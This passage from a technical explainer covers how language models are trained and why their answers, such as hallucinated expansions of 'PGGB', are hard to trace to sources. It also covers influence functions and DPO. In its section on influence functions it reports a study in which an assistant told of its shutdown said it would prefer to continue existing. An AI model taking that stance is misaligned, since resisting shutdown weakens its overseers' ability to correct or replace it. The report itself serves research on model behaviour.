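# How a language model turns training into token-by-token answers, and why those answers are hard to audit

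## What is a language model, and what would it mean to audit its answer?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these programs. The idea goes back to the late 1940s, when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, devised a game in which a player guesses a hidden passage letter by letter and is told the right letter after a miss. *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), reprints a round in which the player gets most word endings right and misses mainly at the start of new words. Today's models do much the same job, but they assign a probability to every candidate instead of naming one.

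### Tokens, parameters and context

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, often with a space attached. Tokens in other languages are smaller. In a German example from Jurafsky and Martin, "Trägheit" (inertia) and "Energieinhalt" (energy content) take three tokens each. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of numbered tokens. In GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the word "induction" is number 14355 in a vocabulary of 50,257. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a study of how language models determine causal structure in text, is the source of this example and lists some current vocabularies at over 200,000 tokens.

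Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3*, the published description of a 2026 model from another Chinese company, Moonshot, gives 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are used to process any one token. Training produces these numbers without anyone writing them by hand or labeling what each one does.

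The context is all the text available to the model when it computes the next token, including instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any tools. Kimi K3 accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens, more than enough to hold *War and Peace*. Users usually see only part of the context, because the company running a chatbot puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, before what they type. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude runs to thousands of tokens. The context grows during a conversation but the parameters don't change, so anything the model picked up only from the conversation is lost when it ends. Examining an answer afterwards therefore requires the full context, including the hidden instructions, and the exact version of the model.

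### The probability of a text

Mathematically, a language model is a function that takes a context and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one and are called the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with the words "So long and thanks for". Their hypothetical model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, with almost no probability left for words such as "of" or "wasn't".

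To produce text, software picks one token from the list, appends it to the context and runs the function again. It often picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities, which a setting called temperature can first sharpen or flatten. Question answering works the same way. After the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is in the context, it gives "Darwin" a high probability.

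The same function also yields the probability of a whole text, by multiplication. If the software picks "all" in the example above, the next distribution gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability that "So long and thanks for" continues with "all the" is then 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Suppose the model went on to give "fish" 0.9. The probability of "all the fish" would be 0.34 × 0.9, or about 0.3. For a text of n tokens, writing P(b | a) for the probability of b given that a came before, the rule is:

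P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

This product rule is exact, and it lets a model work out the probability of any hundred-token text from a hundred next-token distributions, without storing a probability for every possible text. No machine could store that many. Aboulalaâ (2026) calculates in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of that length.

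Any specific long text is therefore improbable, even the most probable one. Seven tokens with a probability of 0.45 each have a combined probability of about 0.0037, less than 1 in 250. So a low probability for a whole answer is not a sign that something is wrong with it.

A high probability doesn't show that an answer is right. Aboulalaâ defines a probable sequence as one that is typical of the language, which is different from being correct. Training fits the model to text, and nothing in that objective refers to the world the text is about. A widely repeated misquotation can easily be more probable than the accurate wording.

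### Inside the transformer

The function could take many forms. In the 1980s and 1990s the dominant one was the trigram model, which predicted each word from the two before it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) illustrates the limits of this method with two sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…". The first should end in "her mind" and the second in "his mind", but a trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word in both. If the two sentences appear equally often, the model must be wrong at least half the time.

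Nearly all current models use the transformer, a design from 2017 that can draw on the whole context. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) describes a simplified version. First, each token becomes an embedding, a list of typically 1,000 to 10,000 numbers, and the network adds a second list that encodes the token's position. Training arranges the embeddings so that related words lie near each other and some relations between words can be expressed by adding and subtracting their embeddings. In Hohm's example, "Sushi" plus "Germany" minus "Japan" lands close to "Bratwurst".

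Next comes attention, the step that moves information between positions. For each position i the network computes three new lists, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, by multiplying the position's current list by matrices of parameters. It then compares the query at position i with the key at position j, for that position itself and every earlier one, and turns the result into a weight:

weight of j for i = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all positions up to i)

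Here d is the length of the query. The weights add up to one, and the new list for position i is the weighted average of the values. In the example above, this lets the position of the last "of" take in information from "She", seven words back. Positions after i get no weight, because otherwise the network would be predicting a token it had already been given.

After attention, another set of matrices transforms each position's list separately. Attention and this transformation together make up a layer. The network applies many layers in sequence (Kimi K3 has 93), each with different parameters. It then uses the final list at the last position to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the next-token distribution.

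Aboulalaâ stresses that the context and the parameters completely determine the logits, and that randomness enters only when software draws a token. The network produces "Darwin" through the same multiplications as "of" or "the", with no step in which it looks up a statement or compares it with a document.

The path from raw text to a finished answer has four stages: pretraining, post-training, generation and, in many current systems, the use of tools such as web search.

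### Hallucination

On 11 November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that it was a closed-end fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

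All three are wrong, and Claude's version doesn't even have a word beginning with B. The abbreviation's real meaning had been in print for more than a year. In *Building pangenome graphs*, Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) describe the PanGenome Graph Builder (PGGB), software that represents the variation among many genomes as a single graph, without treating any one genome as the reference.

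A hallucination is a plausible false statement produced by a language model. "Plausible" excludes gibberish, which readers can spot for themselves. The definition covers falsehoods whatever their cause, including errors the model reproduces from a mistaken web page and errors that have never appeared before. Kalai and colleagues add that the falsehood is confidently stated, which fits most cases, but confidence can be hard to judge. ChatGPT correctly noted that PGGB can stand for different things, then presented an invented phrase as one of the most common meanings. None of the three chatbots abstained by giving a response such as "I don't know", and none asked where the user had seen the letters.

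One question put to three systems, all now a year old, can't establish an error rate, but it does show that the wording of an answer reveals little about whether it is true. Someone who had never heard of PGGB could not tell from the wording that the stock exchange listing was made up. An invented acronym does little harm, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the same kind of error about an elevator's capacity limit would be more serious.

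### Five questions for an audit

An audit is an attempt to establish how an answer came about and whether anyone should rely on it. For a single claim in a model's answer, that comes down to five questions:

1. Where did the claim come from?
2. What steps led to it?
3. How sure was the model?
4. Would the model give the same answer again?
5. Is the claim true?

They concern, in order, the claim's source, steps, confidence, repeatability and correctness. We learn little about the others from a good result on one. If one of the chatbots had answered "PanGenome Graph Builder", the claim would have been true but could still have been a lucky guess. A model might also answer "Perfect Guard Group Buy" in all of a hundred tries, and the answer would be perfectly repeatable but still false.

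Older ways of getting an answer leave more of a record. Suppose someone looks up PGGB in a laboratory's database of software names. The answer comes from a particular row, and a well-kept database records who entered or edited that row and when. The query shows the steps used to find the answer, and running it again returns the same row until somebody edits it. Confidence is hardly an issue, because the database returns nothing if the row is missing. The entry may be wrong, but an auditor knows which entry to check and whom to ask about it.

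A signed expert report conveys confidence more clearly but is harder to repeat. Its author cites documents, explains the reasoning and says how firmly the conclusion holds, and a court or client can question the author about it line by line. Experts make mistakes too, and their account of how they reached a view may be tidier than their actual thinking. But a named person has committed to a source, an argument and a degree of certainty, and has something to lose if these prove wrong.

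A bare answer from a language model has no database row or signatory behind it. Kalai and colleagues, discussing invented book and article references, say that a neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database filled from the same training data. The company running the model can keep the context, the model version and the probability of each token it produced. These records are useful to an auditor, but they don't show where "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" came from. In this case the fifth question is easy to answer, because searching for the abbreviation turns up the genome software in about a minute, but the other four remain open.

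## What does pretraining store, and can an answer be traced back to it?

ChatGPT produced "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" without searching the web, and the question gave it only four letters as a clue. The basis for the phrase is therefore in the model's parameters, which get most of their content from pretraining. In pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens of an existing text, and software then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Pretraining repeats this step trillions of times.

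### One training step

The software scores each prediction by its cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

loss = −ln P(correct token)

"Correct" means only that the token comes next in the training text. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.2 gives 1.61, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Each halving of the probability adds 0.69, so the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss for a whole text is the sum over its tokens. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the parameters that minimize this total also maximize the probability of the training text. Aboulalaâ points out that choosing parameters this way is the statistical method of maximum likelihood.

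Suppose the training text reads "The capital of Poland is Warsaw". After the first five words, the model gives "Kraków" a probability of 0.6, "Berlin" 0.3 and "Warsaw" 0.1. (A real model would spread some probability over its whole vocabulary.) The loss is 2.30. To reduce it, the software needs to know how the loss responds to a small change in each logit. Writing z for a logit, the loss equals:

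ln(sum of e^z over all tokens) − z of the correct token

Raising any logit by a tiny amount raises the first term by that amount times the token's probability. If the token is the correct one, the second term also takes away the full amount. So the slope of the loss is P − 1 for the correct token and P for every other token. Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its slope, and a step size sets how far. With a step size of 0.58 the numbers come out like this:

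| Next token | Probability before | Slope | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.10 | −0.9 | +0.52 | 0.20 |
| Kraków | 0.60 | +0.6 | −0.35 | 0.50 |
| Berlin | 0.30 | +0.3 | −0.17 | 0.30 |

The loss falls from 2.30 to 1.61. "Kraków" loses the most because the model had favored it the most.

A real step is much smaller, and the software can't set the logits directly because the network computes them from its parameters. Instead it works backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus, a procedure called backpropagation, and obtains a slope for every parameter. Each parameter then changes by a simple rule:

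new value = old value − learning rate × slope

The parameters that training adjusts slightly to make "Warsaw" more likely as the capital of Poland also process the word "capital" in sentences about investment or punishment, and none of them are reserved for facts about Poland.

Each training step also mixes text from many documents. As Aboulalaâ describes the usual practice, the software joins all the documents into one long stream and cuts it into blocks of, say, 4,096 tokens. A long article runs over several blocks, and short ones share a block with their neighbors. The software then averages the slopes over a random batch of blocks before it changes any parameters. If one block gives a parameter a slope of −0.002 and another gives it +0.003, the average is 0.0005, and nobody can recover the two contributions from that average. The next step starts from the changed values and overwrites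 them. A developer can log which text went into which batch, but can't tell from the log what any text contributed to the model's later answers.

### The text behind Olmo 3

Few developers publish what their models read. The main exception is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit whose Olmo models are fully open, meaning that it releases the training data, code and intermediate versions along with the final parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and list the text they used for the first stage of training:

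| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code from GitHub | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| arXiv papers with their formulas | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

The web portion began as 252.6 billion pages. Filters for spam, adult content, odd lengths and languages other than English cut these to about 38.8 billion, and removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. Ai2 then sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, dropped the lowest grades and repeated the best ones up to seven times each. A classifier graded quality by how closely each page resembled examples such as chatbot conversations and explanations from a Reddit forum. Ettinger and colleagues describe no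 filter that checks whether a page is true.

Two further stages complete the base model. Midtraining uses 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and Ettinger and colleagues label more than half of this text synthetic. It includes flashcards made from Reddit threads and reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Someone who traces an answer to one of those flashcards has found machine-written text, at least one step removed from the original source of the fact. The last stage prepares the model for long documents, using 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger.

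The three stages took about 47 days for the larger model, mostly on 1,024 graphics processors. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, including post-training.

Olmo 3 can't contain a copy of all this text. The 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Its first training stage used 5.5 trillion tokens, which come to roughly 25 terabytes at the web pages' average of about 4.5 bytes per token. That is nearly 400 times the size of the model, so training has to discard most of the wording and keep what helps to predict many texts.

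Other developers have since released models on the same terms. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss model, lists every training dataset for download. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 added five small models for researchers with modest equipment. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the models have 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and the release includes 1,707 training snapshots so that others can look for when an ability appears.

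### Facts and repetition

A fact usually has to appear many times in the training data before a model can reproduce it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

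Such a correlation could have other causes, since questions about famous subjects may be easier. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, avoided this problem by training models on invented biographies, which let them control how often each fact appeared. The models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times. If the higher rate carried over to the larger Olmo 3, that model could hold about 8 gigabytes of facts. But real text repeats facts very unevenly, and facts that appear only once are central to a theorem about hallucination by Kalai and colleagues.

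More recent experiments suggest that how often the training text mentions a fact only partly explains whether a model learns it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a small model on 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tested it on facts such as the capital of Poland. Each fact came in three wordings with between 5 and 60 possible answers, and counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first every time. For 3,221 of the facts, the two things concerned (Warsaw and Poland, say) appeared together in Wikipedia at least ten times, yet the model had learned only 20.5% of these. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Christoph and colleagues in which models recalled facts whose two halves never appeared together in training, apparently by combining related facts with information about which answers are common.

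The direction in which a text states a fact also affects whether a model can recall it. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 on celebrities and their parents. The model could name a given celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it readily named Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but had much more trouble naming her son.

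The loss explains why this can happen. A training step on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes "Mary" more probable after "Tom Cruise's mother is". The step doesn't include predicting "Tom Cruise" from his mother's name, so it doesn't train that direction. The failure concerns recall from the parameters, and a model that has the sentence in its context can usually answer both questions. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva et al., 2024) found that also training on reversed text greatly reduces the problem. The 2023 percentages shouldn't be treated as a description of current models, but the mechanism still matters to an auditor because a correct answer in one direction is weak evidence about the other.

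### Matching an answer to training text

The simplest way to look for an answer's source is to search the training data for its words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for Ai2's models within seconds. It highlights passages in an answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data.

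An answer of 458 tokens contains more than 100,000 different stretches, and scanning the whole training collection for each one would be impractical. OLMoTrace instead uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted in dictionary order by the words that start there. All occurrences of "the space needle was built" are therefore next to each other in the list. To find a phrase, OLMoTrace checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. About 42 halvings are enough to search 4.6 trillion entries.

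The tool needs only one such lookup for each position in the answer. It searches for all the text from that position to the end. That full text almost never occurs in the training data, but the search still finds where it would belong in the list. One of the two entries next to that point must share the longest possible opening with the text, and that shared opening is the longest match from that position. The tool then drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

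Almost any answer contains many matches on common phrases such as "one of the most", so OLMoTrace keeps only the most distinctive matches. It multiplies the general frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. For each match it keeps, it fetches up to ten documents and ranks them with BM25, a keyword-search formula that gives rare words more weight.

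On 98 answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds per answer. It ran on a single rented machine with 40 terabytes of fast storage and no graphics processor. It is less clear how useful the documents are. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade their relevance from 0 to 3, and in the final version the top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

Some of the results are very helpful. When an Olmo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same words in the training data, and a user could follow a link to the original web page and judge whether to trust it. When the model solved a competition problem in combinatorics, one step of its calculation (the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 is 210) appeared verbatim in the post-training data. That doesn't show that the model copied the step, but it is a reason to be cautious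 about crediting the model with original reasoning.

Exact matching can miss a source when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, a common way to disguise copying. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. Beyond 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than a method called HST, on a scale where 100 means the true source always ranks first. Each renamed variable breaks the match into shorter pieces, which occur in many unrelated programs.

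Invented phrases are even harder to trace. DeepSeek expanded PGGB as "Perfect Guard Group Buy". If no document contains that phrase, a search could at most find documents with fragments of it, such as "group buy", and these wouldn't explain why the model put the fragments together.

### Estimating a document's influence

A different approach ignores wording and estimates how the model would have changed if its training data had included one more or one fewer document. The direct test is to retrain the model without the document. For a model like Olmo 3, each run costs $2.75 million and there are billions of documents, so this isn't feasible. Influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics, use the finished model to estimate what retraining would show.

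These tracing methods use the same slopes as training. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the loss has slopes of 2 and −1 on a training document and 3 and 1 on the answer. Multiplying the matching slopes and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5. With a learning rate of 0.01, one more training step on this document would lower the answer's loss by about 0.05, making the answer more probable. A document with slopes of 1 and −3 gives zero, so a step on it would have almost no effect on the answer, even if it covered the same subject.

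This product covers only a single step. Had the document been there all along, the rest of the training data would have pushed back against some of the changes it caused. The full formula corrects for this with the Hessian H, a table of how each slope responds to a change in each parameter:

influence = (slopes for the answer) · H⁻¹ · (slopes for the document)

For 32 billion parameters this table would have about 10²¹ entries, so every practical method approximates it.

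Grosse, Bae and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, using models from Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, an assistant was told it was about to be shut down and replied that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts merely shared words with the reply. One was a news report about a government with "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal is reluctant to part with a spaceship's crew, followed by a story about a man close to death in a desert.

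This may not be the origin of the assistant's reply, because Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the pretraining data, and more influential texts may exist. They also applied the method to the pretrained model, whereas the assistant that gave the reply had been trained further. More broadly, they found that influence is spread over a great many texts. The reversal problem also appeared when they traced answers back to training texts, since a text had a noticeable effect only if words related to the question came before words related to the answer.

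In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched an entire training set with a method called TrackStar. The set contained 365 million passages, or about 160 billion tokens, and was used to train a Google DeepMind model with 8 billion parameters. To make the search feasible, they compressed the slopes for each passage from billions of numbers to 65,536. The index still took up 87 terabytes, about twice the storage OLMoTrace needs for nearly 30 times as much text.

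### Why a matching text may not be the cause

Chang and colleagues ran TrackStar and BM25 on the same 5,415 facts. BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, with at least one in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, against 51.5% for TrackStar. But TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model. When the researchers gave the model one extra training step on each retrieved passage, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 2.11 percentage points with TrackStar's passages and 0.83 with BM25's.

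Keyword search might have picked unusually poor statements, so a separate test using Wikipedia sentences known to contain each fact is more informative. A training step on one of these sentences raised the probability of the right answer by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a sentence TrackStar selected. An extra step at the end of training doesn't measure the effect a passage had months earlier, when the model was still changing quickly. But the result undermines the assumption that a model must have learned a fact from a sentence that states it.

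The most influential passage for an answer can be about something else. For the correct answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, it was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, it was the biography of a political scientist in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that the answer may have been a guess based on the name. If so, the model had no record of the death, and an auditor who found a document confirming the answer would be wrong to conclude that the model had learned it there. Other results seem to be noise, such as the top passage for Cadillac's origin in Detroit, which was an announcement for a comics podcast.

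Chang and colleagues also looked at 1,592 questions that the model got wrong and found a passage supporting the model's answer for 28.5% of them, often because the question had more than one right answer. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the answer key had "comedian". Most of the influential passages contained only part of the question or answer, which fits a model that guesses from fragments. This may be the closest that tracing comes to explaining a hallucination like the ones about PGGB, and it yields only loosely related texts, none of which can be identified as the answer's source.

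The most direct check so far is a 2026 experiment in which Sindlinger and colleagues retrained their models after removing every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact. For less common names, they removed sentences that mentioned either half. They did this for all of the roughly 660 facts the Wikipedia model had learned. The retrained model got 261 of them wrong but still got around 400 right. The filter probably missed some rewordings, and a model can sometimes pick the right city from a list because it is the most familiar one, but the model didn't need the obvious sources for most of the facts.

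They then tested whether influence functions could find the removed sentences, using only facts that the model lost without them, which should be the easiest cases. At best, 26% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, or 35% for a second model trained on other text. With one method, two-thirds of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned just one half, such as Paris but not France when the fact was the capital of France. The same methods did better on some points of grammar, reaching 86% for sentences like "there are few cars". The researchers trained only small models, once each, and Grosse and Chang both report that influential texts become more relevant as models grow. Nobody has repeated the retraining test on a model the size of current commercial ones.

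Part of the difficulty is that influence functions estimate the effect of removing a single document. If 500 web pages state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page's influence is close to zero even though together they are responsible for the answer. The method also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the model's parameters would reduce the loss, but developers normally stop well before that.

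In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) look for the training texts that most influenced a given answer. They train the model briefly toward the answer and away from it, then see which training texts become easier or harder to predict. This method outperforms earlier ones on measures of influence, but they still call finding the most influential data an open problem.

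Tracing seems to work better for a general ability than for a single claim. Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty at Georgia Tech sampled 5.68 million documents from Olmo 3's training data and added up their influence by category. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, literature and other writing rich in dialogue had an unusually large effect on questions about social situations. They then made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, and its score on those questions fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. Adding up many noisy estimates lets the errors partly cancel, which isn't possible for one answer about one acronym. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the field should judge its methods by whether they help developers choose training data. That is a reasonable goal, but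 it would do little for someone who wants to know where a particular statement came from.

### Closed training data

Everything above depends on having the training data, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, treats the size of the data, its mix of subjects and direct access for third parties as separate criteria. Of these, only direct access would let someone run a search like OLMoTrace. A detailed enough list of sources might let an outsider rebuild the collection, but any difference in filtering would leave doubt about whether the model was trained on a given page.

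Public web archives don't remove this doubt. Common Crawl supplied three-quarters of Olmo 3's first-stage data, yet only 3.15 billion of the 252.6 billion pages Ai2 started with, a little over 1%, ended up in the final mix. Many of the discarded pages were copies of pages Ai2 kept. For a closed model, finding a claim in Common Crawl shows only that the developer could have used it, which is true of nearly everything on the public web.

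Published parameters only partly help an outsider trace an answer to its training data. Companies that release open-weight models such as Qwen 3 publish the parameters but not the pretraining data. An outsider can compute the slopes for an answer and for any document they choose. But the formula estimates what adding a document to the training data would do, so it gives a number for any text, even one written yesterday, and doesn't show whether the model was trained on it. With a fully closed model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, outsiders can't compute even the slopes.

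The companies themselves could do much more. Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace would work for any model whose provider holds the full training data, and the hardware they describe costs little compared with training. They add that providers may be reluctant because such a tool makes copyrighted, personal or offensive material in the data easier to find. A company could run the search privately or open it to an auditor under confidentiality. The auditor would then get a list of documents that share wording with the answer, but would still have to establish whether any of them had much influence on it.

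## What do the later stages of training change?

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text comes before it. A base model might follow "What does PGGB stand for?" with an answer or with four more quiz questions, since both patterns occur on the web. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by further adjusting the same parameters, using far less data and partly different signals. Even a perfect search of the pretraining text could therefore miss part of the reason for an answer.

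For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues describe a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Instruct went through three stages:

| Stage | Data | What changes the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.15 million prompts with example responses | The loss on each token of the response |
| Preference training | 260,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response | A comparison of the two responses' probabilities |
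| Reinforcement learning | 172,000 prompts, each with a way to score responses | The scores of responses that the model writes itself |

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example dialogues. It uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, but normally computes it only on the assistant's tokens. The model learns to answer questions instead of continuing their text, and to stop when the answer is complete.

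About 302,000 of Instruct's prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Others are requests for mathematics, code or the use of tools. Language models wrote many of the responses, and Ettinger and colleagues replaced older ones from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. They ran tests on code and used programs to check whether responses followed precise instructions. They describe no comparable check on facts in ordinary conversation, so Olmo could learn to imitate GPT-4.1's mistakes.

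### Preference training

An example response gives the model something to imitate but nothing to avoid. Preference training adds that contrast. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the method that was standard at the time. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a number, its reward, that predicts such choices:

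P(A preferred to B) = exp(reward of A) ÷ (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B has a reward of 1, the predicted chance that a grader prefers A is 0.73. Once the reward model fits the graders' choices well enough, it replaces the graders. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and software adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own output.

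A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. To keep the language model close to them, the software compares it with a frozen copy from before this stage, the reference model. It subtracts a penalty from each answer's reward:

penalty = β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

The old probability comes from the reference model, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. The best possible result of this training has an exact formula:

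new probability = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of the same product over all possible answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a model gives either a hedged answer or a confident one, each with a probability of 0.5. The reward is 1 for the hedged answer and 2 for the confident one, and β is 0.5. Each probability is multiplied by e raised to the reward divided by β, which gives 0.5 × e², or 3.69, for the hedged answer and 0.5 × e⁴, or 27.30, for the confident one. Dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, so a modest preference among graders has made the model much more likely to give the confident answer. With β at 5, the probability of the confident answer would rise only to 0.55, and with β at 0.1, it would be almost 1.

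The new probabilities also depend on the old ones. If the confident answer had started at 0.01, the original settings would have raised it only to 0.07. An answer that starts at zero stays at zero, because the formula only reweights answers that the model could already give.

This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is true. The rewards reflect what graders prefer or can check, which may differ from the truth. If graders like firm answers and don't look them up, "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" gains as much as the correct expansion would. Graders who check facts could reverse the two rewards, and the hedged answer would then end at 0.88.

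Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), rearranges the formula to express the reward through the language model's own probabilities. The unknown Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when they are compared. The loss for one pair is then:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(new ÷ old) for the chosen answer − ln(new ÷ old) for the rejected answer])

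Here σ(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. At the start, the new and old probabilities are equal, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.41 when β is 0.5. The updates are largest for pairs the model still ranks the wrong way round.

Olmo 3 was trained with DPO on pairs of answers that no person had compared. For some prompts, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a smaller relative, Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the larger model usually does better. For others, GPT-4.1 judged answers from several models. The model needed the contrast between better and worse answers to improve. A development version of Think started with an average test score of 70.3. Fine-tuning it on the chosen answers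 alone lowered that score to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, paired with the weak ones, raised it to 72.9.

Training on these pairs also had the unintended effect of teaching models to be wordy. Larger models write longer answers, which AI judges tend to prefer, so in about a fifth of the unfiltered pairs the chosen answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. For conversational prompts, Ettinger and colleagues therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

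### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

For some tasks, a program can replace the grader. In Olmo 3's last stage, a math answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. Software also runs tests on code and checks whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit. The model answers each prompt several times. *WildTrace* (2026), which reruns Olmo 3's post-training to study how to detect training data, uses eight answers per prompt. The training signal for each answer is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt's group of answers. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and become more probable, while the wrong ones get −0.25 and become less probable. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every signal is zero, and Ettinger and colleagues discard the group.

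The answer key is a firmer standard than a grader's taste, but only some questions have one. Nearly 50,000 of Instruct's 172,000 prompts at this stage are general conversation. Qwen3 32B scores each response to these prompts between 0 and 1, sometimes without a reference answer. Ettinger and colleagues also drop the drift penalty at this stage and report no harm. When they rewarded only instruction following, scores for it rose but judged chat quality fell, a problem they prevented by mixing tasks.

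The scores of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model after each stage show how uneven the gains are:

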